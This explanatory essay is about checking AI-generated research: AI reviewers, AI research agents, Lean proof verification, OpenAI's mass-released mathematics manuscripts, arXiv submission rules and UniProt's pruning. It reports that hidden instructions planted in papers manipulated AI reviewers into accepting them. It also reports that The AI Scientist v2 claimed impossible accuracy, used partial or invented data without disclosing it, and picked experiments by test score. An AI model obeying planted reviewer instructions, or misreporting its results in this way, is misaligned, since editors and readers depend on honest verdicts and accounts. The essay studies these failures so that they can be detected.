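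These results are better than they look. Some of the alarms that matched no known error may have been real errors that nobody had reported. The authors had missed the known errors, and presumably so had any reviewers, so finding even a fifth of them would be useful if sorting through the false alarms didn't take so long. The model also dates from early 2025, and newer ones are probably better.

AI reviewers can be too lenient as well. In 2025, Keuper studied 1,000 AI-written reviews of papers from a machine-learning conference and found that many models recommended acceptance more than 95% of the time. Major conferences accept a much smaller share of submissions, so a recommendation to accept from one of these models is very little evidence of a paper's quality.

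Authors can also manipulate an AI reviewer's verdict. Keuper added simple hidden instructions to papers and raised the acceptance rate to as much as 100%. Luo and colleagues cite a news report that researchers have already tried this on the AI tools real reviewers use. A journal can remove hidden text fairly easily, but it is much harder to detect an abstract reworded to get a better verdict from an AI reviewer.

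### Faults that a finished paper can hide

Some faults are hard to find because the paper leaves out the evidence. Luo and colleagues showed this with Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two programs that run machine-learning experiments and write papers about them. They gave both programs a new puzzle, sorting strings of coloured shapes by a hidden rule, so that neither could rely on answers in its training data.

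In one test, Luo and colleagues secretly flipped 20% or 30% of the answers in the test data, so even a model that had learned the rule perfectly should have scored only about 80% or 70%. Neither program trained on the test answers, but The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% accuracy in three of 20 runs and 97% in another. It had used only part of the supplied data or invented new data, and its papers didn't always disclose this.

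Luo and colleagues also tested how the programs choose which experiment to report. Machine-learning researchers normally choose a method using training and validation data, then measure it once on separate test data, because choosing by test score inflates the result. In sets of five experiments, Luo and colleagues reversed the test scores so that the experiment with the worst training and validation results had the best test score. The AI Scientist v2 chose that experiment in 49% of trials, compared with none before the reversal. For Agent Laboratory, the share rose from 1% to 10%. A reader who sees only the chosen experiment cannot tell whether it was chosen by test score.

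Luo and colleagues then asked a separate AI model to look for four kinds of fault, using 200 projects for each, half of them faulty. When given only the finished paper, the model flagged 47% of the faulty projects and 44% of the sound ones, barely better than guessing. When also given the code and a log of everything the program had done, it flagged 78% of the faulty projects and 30% of the sound ones. Accuracy rose most for projects that had trained on test data, from 45.5% to 80%, because the code shows which data a program used.

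The researchers inserted some of these faults by hand, and these inserted faults may be easier or harder to detect than faults that arise naturally. The comparison between the two conditions is still convincing because the auditor examined the same projects in both.

With half of the projects faulty, about 72% of the alarms were right when the auditor had the logs and code. Precision would be much lower if faults were rare. Suppose a journal receives 1,000 papers and 50 of them (5%) have a particular fault:

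| | Paper alone | Paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty papers flagged, out of 50 | 24 | 39 |
| Sound papers flagged, out of 950 | 421 | 285 |
| Precision | 5% | 12% |
| Faulty papers in a random sample as large as the number flagged | 22 | 16 |

Even with the logs and code, about seven in eight alarms are false. If only 1% of papers had the fault, instead of 5%, more than 97% of alarms would be false. For half the alarms to be correct at the 5% rate, the auditor would have to flag only about 4% of sound papers instead of 30%, without missing any more of the faulty ones.

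A precision of 12% is too low for rejecting papers automatically, but the flags can help an editor decide what to read first. An editor who investigates the 324 flagged papers would find 39 faulty ones, compared with 16 in a random sample of the same size. Flags based on the paper alone are practically no better than a random choice.

### AI agents given unpublished research questions

Even with complete logs, judging whether research answers its question takes expertise. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished machine-learning papers. The researchers who had written the papers, and had spent months on the same questions, then graded the agents' work. The agents couldn't look up the answers, which weren't online yet.

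One question was about the structure and control of the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when the data given to a model for tabular data no longer resemble the data it was built on. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of credit for the model and extra computing for experiments.

The original authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done nearly all of the engineering without help, including hundreds of experiments, but they tested their best ideas on small or hand-picked datasets and abandoned them too early. One agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal would work, which the reviewer called "a huge leap".

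AI reviewers had raised many of the same objections while the agents were still working. The agents' own reviewing tool never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds, but it listed the worst problems among many minor ones, and the agents added caveats instead of changing the research. An outside AI reviewer recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its opinion too much weight.

This doesn't show that the stricter AI reviewer was accurate. Both papers deserved rejection, so a program that rejects everything would have done just as well. Kirgis and colleagues make this point themselves.

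The graders knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approaches. Human review is also inconsistent. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments at the NeurIPS conference in which two committees disagreed on about a quarter of papers. But the scores were so low, and the graders' reasons so detailed, that taste is unlikely to explain the results. The more serious limitation is that there were only two questions, and newer models may do better.

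Checking in this depth also takes a lot of expert time. Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Auto-Research*, report that an early AI system produced papers for about $15 each, but grading the two papers for Kirgis and colleagues took days of work by people who knew the questions unusually well. Few stored results will ever get that much attention, which makes AI checkers appealing.

### Whether AI systems make the same mistakes

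Catalini and colleagues assumed that AI systems miss many of the same errors but didn't measure the overlap. The assumption is plausible because language models from different companies learn from much of the same text, including the same outdated papers. Wood and colleagues warn that language models keep repeating outdated findings because the older papers often outweigh the newer corrections. Their example is STK19, which biologists once classed as a kinase, an enzyme that attaches phosphate groups to other molecules. STK19 has no kinase activity and instead helps repair DNA. If one model writes "kinase" in the STK19 entry, another model trained on the same papers may well approve it.

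There is some direct evidence that models share errors. In 2025, Kim and colleagues compared the mistakes of more than 350 language models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If each question had four options and the models chose among the wrong ones at random, they would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but the most accurate models' errors were also highly correlated, even across companies.

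Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of their experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from a different company, running in different software. The model reproduced nearly all of the failures they had seen with Claude.

Some of this agreement may arise because certain questions are hard or certain wrong answers are tempting. Neither comparison measured how often two models miss the same error when checking someone else's work. On SPOT, repeated runs rarely found the same errors, so at least some misses are due to chance, and a second run can find errors the first missed.

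Shared mistakes also limit how much a second auditor can reduce false alarms. Suppose the journal with 1,000 papers runs two auditors, each as accurate as the one with access to logs and code, and investigates only the papers that both flag. If their mistakes are independent, both flag 31 faulty papers and 86 sound ones, which raises precision from 12% to 26%. If they always agree, precision stays at 12%.

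When one AI system revises its work until another approves it, bad work gets more chances to pass. Wood and colleagues describe LitSumm, which writes summaries of research on RNA and has a language model compare each one with its sources. The pass rate rose from about 85% on the first attempt to 97% after up to four rewrites. Many summaries probably improved. But if the checker wrongly passes a bad summary 20% of the time, and its decisions are independent, a summary that stays bad through five attempts has a 67% chance of passing.

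Wood and colleagues nevertheless favour having several independent models check each other before a curator sees the result. They don't report measurements of how well this works, but AI reviewers can sometimes find errors that people miss. *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini* (Woodruff, Cohen-Addad and colleagues, 2026) describes a cryptography preprint that claimed a major breakthrough. Its definition required a property to hold perfectly, but the construction achieved it only in a weaker, statistical sense. The first human reviewers missed this fatal flaw, but a Gemini model found it when instructed to write a review, criticise its own findings and revise them.

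That case comes from a collection of successes, many of them by researchers at Google, which makes Gemini. It shows that an AI reviewer can find a subtle error, but it gives no estimate of recall or precision.

Testing a result is a better safeguard than asking another model to judge it. Woodruff and colleagues describe a physics problem in which the model wrote code to check its derivations numerically and dropped those that failed. Kirgis and colleagues describe an agent that abandoned its main claim after comparing its method with a rival method under the same training budget.

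A test is less independent when the model that produced the answer also writes the test. Kong and colleagues point out that AI-written code can run without errors and still implement the wrong algorithm. A model that misinterprets a question may repeat the error in both its answer and its test. It is safer to use a test that the model didn't create, such as a comparison with a measured protein structure or, in mathematics, a run through a proof checker.

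## Proof libraries, where software does the checking

A program can do much of the checking in mathematics without sharing the author's blind spots. In 2013 Harald Helfgott, a mathematician at France's National Center for Scientific Research, claimed to have proved the ternary Goldbach conjecture, that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that the first version had problems and that the argument eventually ran to more than 500 pages. By November 2026 a formal version had passed a computer check. Anyone who trusts the checker can now accept the theorem without reading those pages, as long as the theorem written in the computer's language is the one Helfgott meant.

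### How Lean checks a proof

Most of the recent AI results in mathematics use the proof assistant Lean. A theorem goes through it in four steps:

1. A person or AI system writes the statement in Lean's language, using definitions from a library.
2. They write the proof, mostly as short commands called tactics. One tactic simplifies an equation, for example, and another splits a problem into cases.
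3. Lean expands the tactics into a fully detailed proof, in which every step applies one of a few basic rules.
4. A small program called the kernel checks each of those steps.

Only the kernel has to be right, because it rejects any faulty step, whether the step comes from a bug in a tactic or from an AI system. The kernel could have a bug too, but it is small enough for experts to examine closely, and people have written separate programs that can check the same proofs.

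The following theorem looks like the ternary Goldbach conjecture, and its proof takes one line:

```lean
theorem ternary_goldbach (n : ℕ) (h5 : 5 < n) (hodd : Odd n) :
    ∃ p q r : ℕ, p.Prime → q.Prime → r.Prime → p + q + r = n :=
  ⟨0, 0, 0, fun hp => absurd hp Nat.not_prime_zero⟩
```

The symbol ∃ means "there exist", and each arrow means "if … then". So the theorem states that there are three numbers which, if they are all prime, add up to n. The last line of the code uses zero for all three. Zero is not prime, so the condition is false, and an "if … then" statement with a false condition is always true. The proof is therefore valid.

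The author should have joined the conditions with "and" (∧ in Lean), which would have required three actual primes. A careful reader might notice that the proof never uses the assumptions that n is odd and greater than 5. Lean warns about unused assumptions but still accepts the theorem.

### What the kernel leaves to people

| Question | Who or what can answer it |
|---|---|
| Does every step follow from the ones before? | The kernel |
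| Does the proof rely on an unproved assumption? | A Lean command, if someone runs it |
| Do the statement and its definitions mean what the author intended? | Someone who knows both the subject and Lean |
| Is the result new? | Someone who knows the literature |
| Is it worth keeping? | The people who maintain the library |

Unproved assumptions are the easiest of these problems to find. An author can declare a new axiom and derive the theorem from it, or skip a step with the command `sorry`. Lean tracks both, and the command `#print axioms` lists every assumption a theorem depends on. Most proofs need only three standard axioms, so anything else on the list is worth checking.

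Definitions take more care. For natural numbers, Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0, and its main library defines division by zero as 0. These conventions spare authors from proving that every subtraction and division makes sense, but they can slightly change the meaning of a formula copied from a textbook. The ternary Goldbach conjecture needs only a few simple definitions, but in algebraic geometry a reader may have to check a long chain of them to understand a single line.

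AI systems have made such translations badly and, more recently, well. In May 2026 Meta published what it presented as formal versions of 26 mathematics textbooks, which Quanta Magazine describes as riddled with errors. The kernel doesn't accept invalid steps, so many of the errors were presumably in the statements and definitions. In September Anthropic announced that a large group of AI agents had written a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, and experts concluded that the proof worked. By November Anthropic could do the same job in 30 hours.

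Even a correct formal proof may not match the paper published with it. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* reports that an OpenAI model spent 88 hours on a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for fluid flow, and that formalising and verifying it took another 17. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and his team then found that the Lean proof doesn't match the written one. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, so the result probably stands. OpenAI has suggested that its models may have found two different proofs. In that case, mathematicians who study the paper are reading an argument that Lean hasn't checked.

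A Lean check doesn't show whether a result is new either. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists them, replied that "open" on the site only means he doesn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found answers in existing papers, as The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports. Finding them was useful, and those answers would have passed a formal check.

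The same problem came up in August 2026, when OpenAI released *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* with a Lean proof for every result. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. Some AI results do turn out to be new. Woodruff and colleagues give the example of Erdős problem 728, on the divisibility of factorials, which an AI system called Aristotle solved and Terence Tao and others verified.

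### Getting a theorem into mathlib

Lean's main shared library, mathlib, held roughly two million lines of definitions and proofs in 2025. To add something, a contributor opens a pull request. Software rebuilds the library with the change and checks the style of the new code. Volunteers then review it, and one of a small group of maintainers decides whether to accept it. The project asks contributors who have used AI to disclose it, and expects them to understand the code well enough to answer reviewers' questions.

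By the time a reviewer looks at a pull request, Lean has usually confirmed that the proof is valid, so the discussion is mostly about whether other people will be able to use the theorem. If a theorem about real numbers also holds for complex numbers, a reviewer will probably ask for the general version, because otherwise someone will have to prove it again. Reviewers also look for duplicates, unclear names and proofs that slow down the build or are likely to break when the library changes.

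New definitions get the most scrutiny because later work depends on them. If mathlib had two unconnected definitions of the same object, even correct ones, a theorem about one couldn't be used for the other until somebody proved them equivalent.

AI can produce more valid code than reviewers could read. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has about 13 million lines, more than six times the size of mathlib in 2025. At 200 lines an hour and 1,500 hours a year, one reviewer would need about 43 years to read it. Nobody has to read it to believe the theorem, but bringing it up to mathlib's standards would take a great deal of work, and much of it is probably too specialised to be worth adding. Verification pressure in a proof library can therefore be close to zero for the validity of proofs but very high for everything else reviewers care about.

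Some projects have dropped that part of the review. Reservoir, Lean's index of packages, lists a library built by AI agents in which the kernel is "the only truth oracle". Its developers claim that even a hostile agent can't poison the library. They are right about invalid proofs, but an agent could upload the one-line "ternary_goldbach" above, and another agent searching by name could report that the library contains a proof of the conjecture. The damage would be limited because any later Lean proof that needed three actual primes would fail.

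Lean's public leaderboard for AI systems that write formal proofs already uses a safer division of labour. Reviewers examine each new problem before adding it, and software verifies the solutions. Reviewers therefore spend their time on the problem statements, which software can't judge, and need to check each one only once, however many solutions arrive.

Proof libraries also handle corrections much better than protein databases do. A Lean proof refers to an earlier theorem instead of copying it. If someone corrects a faulty definition, Lean rechecks everything that depends on it and reports the proofs that no longer work. When a Swiss-Prot curator corrects an entry, nobody gets a comparable list of the annotations that came from it.

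### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the model had worked on about 4,000 problems. The manuscripts form 372 families, each of which may include consequences or alternative proofs of a main result. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that OpenAI claims to have fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and settled special cases of another 27%.

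About 42% of the main results had complete Lean proofs. If each family has one main result, about 156 had a formal proof and about 216 did not. Quanta Magazine puts the formalised share at about a third, while Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* cites a company representative who said that about half of the results lacked full verification. Some of these figures may count manuscripts and others main results.

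People still needed to check that the statements of the 156 formal proofs matched the original problems. According to Leech and colleagues, nobody had confirmed this as of 10 October. At two hours per statement, one expert could check them all in about eight weeks, although a statement with many unfamiliar definitions would take longer.

In its repository notes, OpenAI warns that "some of the unformalized results could have issues" (quoted in Fortnow, 2026, *OpenAI Math Collection*). Fortnow's index of the papers on computer science and related fields marks the families that have a Lean proof, so readers can treat the others with more caution.

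OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts a day after releasing them. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that two others relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). None of the three had a Lean proof, according to thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). It is unclear who found the error. Fakti.bg reports that OpenAI credited an internal audit, whereas Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

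OpenAI revised 14 other manuscripts, repairing proofs, correcting claims, clarifying assumptions and dependencies, and fixing an outdated citation. Leech and colleagues consider repairs like these normal in research mathematics. The revisions and withdrawals affected 17 of the 722 manuscripts, or 2.4%, but that isn't an error rate, because nobody could have checked the other 705 properly in a day.

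The true rate could be much higher. Suppose the model wrongly reported solving just 1% of the roughly 3,600 problems that aren't in the release. OpenAI would then have had about 36 false solutions to remove. If it published them all, and they were all among the 216 main results without a Lean proof, one in six of those would be wrong. This is only an illustration, but it is a good reason to want details of the failures. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, has asked OpenAI to publish the problems that the model couldn't solve.

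Outside checking has been slow. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 of the manuscripts on number theory. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). He expects the community to take time to accept the results. At the end of November, Infobae reported that Sutherland expected most of the manuscripts to be right or fixable but thought some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones.

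The writing makes the results harder to check. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI garbage and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them. A colleague of the mathematician Melissa Lee couldn't understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems. Hector Pasten, in Chile, was more positive about the papers he saw and thought they cited other people's work better than before.

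72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a summary of a *Financial Times* article, describes how Dongryul Kim, a number theorist, found that OpenAI's proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture removed several technical difficulties from his own work. The proof had not yet passed review, and Kim wasn't sure that anybody understood it. If it turns out to be wrong, any work that relies on it will need to be rechecked.

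A Lean proof would settle whether the theorem is true, but it wouldn't necessarily help Kim understand it. Ravi argues that human understanding is likely to become the bottleneck, because developers invest far more in generating and formally verifying results than in explaining them. That seems plausible for mathematics, where researchers often value a proof mainly for the method it introduces.

Alex Townsend of Cornell University thinks OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first. OpenAI had done something similar in August, when every result came with a formal proof. But in late October it claimed a proof that Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, is well defined. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI is withholding the 1,147-page proof while five physicists decide what to do with it, and they want to be convinced that it is correct before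 releasing it. This keeps a possible error from spreading but leaves the checking to very few people. Townsend's approach avoids both problems, but it delays results that are hard to formalise.

### Splitting a long proof with leanblueprint

The sign error affected three manuscripts because two of them depended on the third. Leanblueprint, a tool by the mathematician Patrick Massot, shows such dependencies. An expert writes the proof as a series of short claims and records which earlier claims each one uses. The software draws a graph of the claims, coloured to show which already have a Lean proof and which are ready for someone to work on.

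Suppose a theorem follows from claims A and B, and B follows from C. One person can prove the theorem from A and B while others are still working on those claims. Each unfinished claim has a statement, with `sorry` in place of its proof. Once the last `sorry` is gone, the kernel has checked the whole argument. Ma points out that this lets people who aren't experts in the subject help, since they need to understand only the claim they are working on. In late 2023, Tao and a group of volunteers used leanblueprint to formalise a new proof in combinatorics in about three weeks.

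Mistakes in a proof's intermediate claims do little harm. If a claim is too weak, the proof that uses it will fail until someone fixes it, and if a claim is too strong, it may be false and impossible to prove. People therefore need to check only the final statement and the definitions it depends on, even if there are thousands of claims in between. Dividing the proof into these claims is the hard part, and still takes expert judgement.

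This method also finds mistakes in published work. The startup Axiom Math reported finding 96 errors in 47 published papers while formalising the classification of finite simple groups, a proof that runs to tens of thousands of pages. Referees had presumably read most of those papers before publication. The company said all the errors were minor and correctable, so the theorem still holds.

### Why the method stops at nature

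Outside mathematics, a proof assistant can check whether a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but testing the assumptions usually requires an experiment. A biologist could enter "AllA releases ammonia" in Lean as an axiom and derive consequences for bacteria and fungi. Lean's kernel would accept every valid step, even though the experiment by Percudani and colleagues showed that the axiom is false.

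Splitting up an argument also works less well when the parts are uncertain. A theorem that depends on 20 proved claims is as certain as any one of them. If a biological conclusion depends on 20 findings, each with an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that all 20 are right is only about 36%. Ma, who proposes similar blueprints for other sciences, therefore expects the blueprints to make arguments easier to inspect, but not to certify those arguments.

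Formal methods can still help with the mathematical parts of science. For example, they can confirm that an analysis program computes the formula in the paper.

Yang–Mills theory shows how separate mathematical and experimental checking can be. Physicists have relied on it for decades without a proof that it is well defined, because its predictions match their measurements. If OpenAI's proof is correct, it will settle an important mathematical question, but physicists will still need experiments to test whether the theory describes particles they haven't yet measured.

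## How databases ration verification, and how far users trust the labels

Lean can check every proof in a library, but no program can do the same for results about enzymes or crystals, or for survey articles. The people who run databases of such material have to decide which results experts check. They can refuse a class of results, keep checked and unchecked entries apart, penalise careless submitters or remove entries. Operators of large databases have tried all four, mostly without measuring the effect.

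### Refusing some results and separating others

Since October 2006 the Protein Data Bank has refused structures that researchers have only computed. A structure must be based largely on measurements of a real specimen, and since 2008 anyone who deposits a crystal structure has also had to supply the X-ray data. The rule takes fairly little work to enforce, because staff only have to check whether the measurements are there.

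The PDB archive doesn't accept computed structures, which go to other databases such as AlphaFold's. RCSB PDB's website has shown both computed and measured structures since 2022, with a different symbol for each. If the archive had accepted AlphaFold's predictions, they would have far outnumbered the measured structures, and anyone who wanted to train a model on measurements would first have to filter out the predictions.

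The number of errors the rule has kept out is hard to estimate, because no comparable archive accepted everything. Predictions can also enter indirectly, through the AlphaFold models that crystallographers use to interpret X-ray data. Where the data are weak, some of a model's mistakes may remain in the deposited structure.

UniProt accepts unchecked entries but keeps them in a separate section. Schnoes and colleagues found far fewer errors in the reviewed section, but this doesn't show that the separation reduced errors, because curators tend to choose well-studied proteins, which are easier to get right. The separation lets users find the better entries, but it helps only those who use it. ProtNLM's developers, for example, trained their model on both sections.

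*The Preprint Evolution* (Bedin, 2026) proposes a similar split for arXiv, with one stream for papers that have a journal acceptance or a final DOI (a permanent identifier) and another for drafts for discussion. Bedin, an astronomer, complains that readers now have to follow several unchecked versions of the same work.

A published reply, *Comment on* (2026), argues that the split would delay many papers without reducing their number. Its author posts manuscripts on arXiv at least two days before sending them to a journal, so that readers can point out mistakes and missing references. Early posting is therefore a form of verification that requires nothing from the database. However, Bedin's second stream would still accept drafts, so papers would be delayed only if authors held them back to avoid the lower tier. Neither piece tests what authors or readers would do.

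### arXiv's rules for submitters

arXiv's peer-review requirement for computer science surveys also covers position papers, according to its notice *Attention Authors* (2025). Moderators had previously accepted both at their own discretion. HKUST Library quotes arXiv's complaint that generative AI makes papers "fast and easy to write", especially those without new results.

*LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (2026) tested this reasoning. Over three years, it estimated AI use in computer science at 21.4% for review papers and 14.0% for the rest, which supports arXiv's claim. But in 2025 the section received only about 12,000 review papers and 141,000 others. The 2025 estimate for reviews was 43.3%, or about 5,200 papers if it is read as a share of papers. Even at the lower three-year average of 14.0%, nearly 20,000 of the other papers would contain AI-written text. The study concludes that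 the rule makes little sense as a way to save moderators' time.

That conclusion may be too harsh. Moderators give research papers only a basic check, but to accept a survey at their discretion, they had to judge its quality. Reviews could therefore take up much more than 8% of the moderators' time. The study's other objection is harder to answer. The rule would exclude nearly half of Computers and Society papers but only 3% of computer vision papers, so it would mostly burden fields where reviews and position papers are a normal way to publish.

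Some of the refused papers will appear elsewhere. The Stanford Digital Repository has already invited the university's authors to post them there and get a DOI immediately. This reduces arXiv's workload, but a search engine or an AI agent can still find the papers.

The rule also makes arXiv depend on journal review, which has its own biases. *AI-Augmented Research* (2026) models an AI system that summarises a field by counting papers for and against a claim. Suppose the AI's usual answer is wrong and a share s of papers repeat it. The remaining authors work carefully, and each gets the right answer with probability q. Reviewers accept papers that disagree with the AI with probability r and accept all the others. Correct papers are in the majority when

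(1−s) × q × r > 1 − (1−s) × q

which means that s must be below 1 − 1/(q(1+r)). With q = 0.9, careful authors win as long as fewer than 44% of papers repeat the AI, provided that reviewers accept every dissenting paper. If reviewers accept only half of the dissenting papers, the limit falls to 26%, and if they accept fewer than about one in nine, the summary is wrong however few authors copy the AI.

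On an unrefereed server r is 1, which is the argument for leaving arXiv open. But the model generously assumes that no paper mills post invented dissent, and it matters for arXiv's rule only if journals do reject papers because they contradict an AI system. The model is a stronger reason for the preprint label to say clearly that nobody has checked a paper than for arXiv to accept every survey.

arXiv's strictest measure concerns authors who don't check what a language model has written. In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computing section, announced a one-year ban for submissions with incontrovertible evidence of this, such as fabricated references or a leftover instruction to fill in the real numbers. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) reports that banned authors would afterwards need a peer-reviewed venue to accept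 their work before they could post it.

arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, described a somewhat milder version to CERN Courier (2026) in July. Suspended authors can ask for reinstatement after the year. In some cases arXiv will ask them for work that has passed peer review, but this restriction typically ends after three such papers. Software screens for suspect manuscripts before they are posted, and readers can report those it misses. Co-authors normally share responsibility, unless someone added their names without consent.

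Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, doubts that arXiv can enforce the ban. He points to the estimate by Zhao and colleagues, which implies thousands of manuscripts with fabricated references each year. Handling 5,000 cases at two hours each, including appeals, would take six or seven full-time staff. Richardson also warns that if arXiv punishes only a few authors, the rest will have little reason to change.

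Selective enforcement may work better than he expects against careless authors. If arXiv catches one offender in 50, a one-year ban means each offender loses about a week of access on average. Checking a reference list might take an hour or two, so an author who knows about the ban and needs arXiv has good reason to check. A paper mill has much less to lose, because it can submit under the next customer's name. Authors may also use software to fix their reference lists without improving the research.

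No count of suspensions seems to be public, so it is too early to say whether the ban has had any effect. Sigurðsson says the growing number of papers held back for review is a major strain on staff and moderators. Detection tools also go out of date quickly, because both the models and their users change.

The newest rule, which doesn't depend on detection, has limited each submitter to two new papers per calendar month since 1 October 2026, according to *Recent Reversal in Single-Authored Papers* (2026). A paper counts only against the person who submits it, so a team can spread its papers across its members, but someone working alone can't. Single-author papers made up about 17% of submissions in the third quarter of 2026, up from 11% a year earlier. The limit will slow a few very prolific submitters, but it can't reduce growth from many people who each post one or two papers.

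### UniProt's removal of unreviewed entries

UniProt carried out the largest removal in stages, from release 2025_04 to release 2026_02. Al-Fatlawi and Schroeder analysed its records as of 20 January 2026. By then, 125.9 million entries that had last appeared in the main collection in 2025 remained only in the UniParc archive. UniProt had marked another 58.8 million for removal and planned to keep 141.1 million.

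The reorganisation's stated aims are to reduce redundancy, make searches more efficient and concentrate on well-supported records. Genome sequencing prompted it. Raposo and colleagues, who include members of the UniProt team, describe exponential growth in imported proteomes, many of them redundant or poorly characterised. They don't attribute the reorganisation to AI-generated entries.

UniProt keeps every reviewed entry, the proteins in its reference proteomes, and some other unreviewed entries with valuable data, such as a measured structure. For species other than viruses, software chooses the reference proteomes using a priority score:

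score = 11,001 × (curators chose it) + 1,000 × (software chose it before) + 5,000 × completeness + 5,000 × representativeness

The first two terms count as 1 for yes and 0 for no. Completeness is the share of expected genes that are present, minus the share that are fragmented, and representativeness is the share of the species' protein groups that the proteome covers. The last three terms add up to at most 11,000, so a curator's choice always takes precedence. If curators haven't chosen a proteome, the one that software chose before stays unless another scores more than 0.2 higher on completeness and representativeness combined. This keeps the collection stable, and only about 2% of reference proteomes changed status between releases 2025_04 and 2026_01.

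None of the terms measures whether a protein's annotation is correct. UniProt does exclude genomes with quality warnings, so the proportion of faulty sequences has probably fallen. But it still keeps incorrect functional annotations in complete, representative proteomes and removes correct ones in redundant proteomes.

The effect varied greatly between groups of organisms. In this table, based on Al-Fatlawi and Schroeder's counts, entries are in millions:

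| | Last present in 2025 | Marked for removal | Retained | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viruses | 0.7 | 4.0 | 0.7 | 13% |
| Archaea | 4.3 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 23% |
| Bacteria | 114.9 | 31.6 | 70.9 | 33% |
| Eukaryotes (animals, plants, fungi and others) | 6.0 | 22.3 | 67.9 | 71% |
| Total | 125.9 | 58.8 | 141.1 | 43% |

Al-Fatlawi and Schroeder give slightly lower shares for most groups and 62.5% for eukaryotes, because they also count 15.9 million entries removed before 2025. The table implies a 57% decrease because it includes entries removed early in 2025. Raposo and colleagues report a 43% decrease because they measure from release 2025_03, which must have held about 248 million entries.

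Viruses lost the largest share of entries, but many of those entries were repetitive. More than 63,000 matched one HIV protein, Gag, and UniProt marked over 99% of them for removal. A biologist who wants to know what Gag does loses almost nothing, though someone studying how HIV evolves may need those variants.

The loss of archaea (single-celled organisms distinct from bacteria) is more worrying. Many have never been grown in a laboratory and are known only from DNA in environmental samples. The selection software skips most genomes from such samples, as well as species with only a provisional name, so some lineages have no entries left in the main collection. Little is known about their proteins, so a near-identical copy elsewhere in UniProt is less likely to replace them.

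The rule can also remove important entries for well-studied species. Entry A8E194 describes BCR-ABL1, a fused human protein that drives some leukaemias and is the target of well-known drugs. UniProt marked the entry for removal because it isn't part of a reference proteome. Al-Fatlawi and Schroeder found this one case and didn't count similar ones.

The sequences remain in UniParc, where anyone can retrieve them, but they no longer appear in a standard search, and UniParc lacks most of the annotation. A laboratory that identifies proteins by matching fragments against UniProt could miss a protein that has moved, or match its fragments to the most closely related protein instead.

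Once complete, the removal will reduce the number of unreviewed entries for each reviewed one from 350 to about 245, without anyone checking more entries. Nobody seems to have audited a random sample before and after, so it is unknown whether the remaining entries are more accurate.

Removal can also break the record of where an annotation came from. Goudey and colleagues had already found millions of records whose source no longer existed. Al-Fatlawi and Schroeder ask UniProt to publish with each release a file that shows whether an entry was kept, merged or moved to the archive. Software could then at least follow an old reference to the right sequence.

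Removing a wrong result also means correcting the conclusions that depend on it. The Conservation Research Institute at Cambridge reports that most systematic reviews citing a retracted paper are still uncorrected a year after notification. In 2025 its researchers proposed a network of databases that would automatically remove compromised studies and recalculate the conclusions that relied on them. The network is still a proposal, but it would give medicine or ecology something like Lean's ability to recheck everything after a definition changes.

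### Choosing which entries to check

Curators who can check only a few hundred entries should decide whether to estimate the database's error rate or prevent as much harm as possible, because the best entries to check depend on the goal.

To estimate a database's error rate, its managers should pick entries to check at random. If curators check 400 and find 40 wrong, the rate is probably between 7% and 13%. The precision depends on the sample size and hardly at all on the size of the database, so 400 entries would be enough for all of UniProt. At an hour per entry, the check would take one curator about three months.

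The main difficulty is entries that nobody can confirm or refute. If 60 of the 400 sampled entries describe proteins without any useful evidence, the error rate could be from 10% to 25%, even before accounting for sampling error. Leaving those 60 out would make the database look better understood than it is. An overall rate can also hide a protein family in which nearly every label is wrong, so large, high-risk families may need their own samples.

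To prevent harm, curators should start with results that are likely to be wrong and that many others depend on. Multiplying the chance of error by the number of dependants gives the expected number of wrong dependants. In this invented example, each dependant inherits any error in its source:

| Result | Chance of error | Dependants | Expected wrong dependants | Hours to check | Expected wrong dependants per hour |
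|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotation rule | 10% | 3,000 | 300 | 20 | 15 |
| Well-studied enzyme | 2% | 5,000 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| Machine-generated name | 40% | 10 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Protein that nobody has reused | 60% | 0 | 0 | 40 | 0 |

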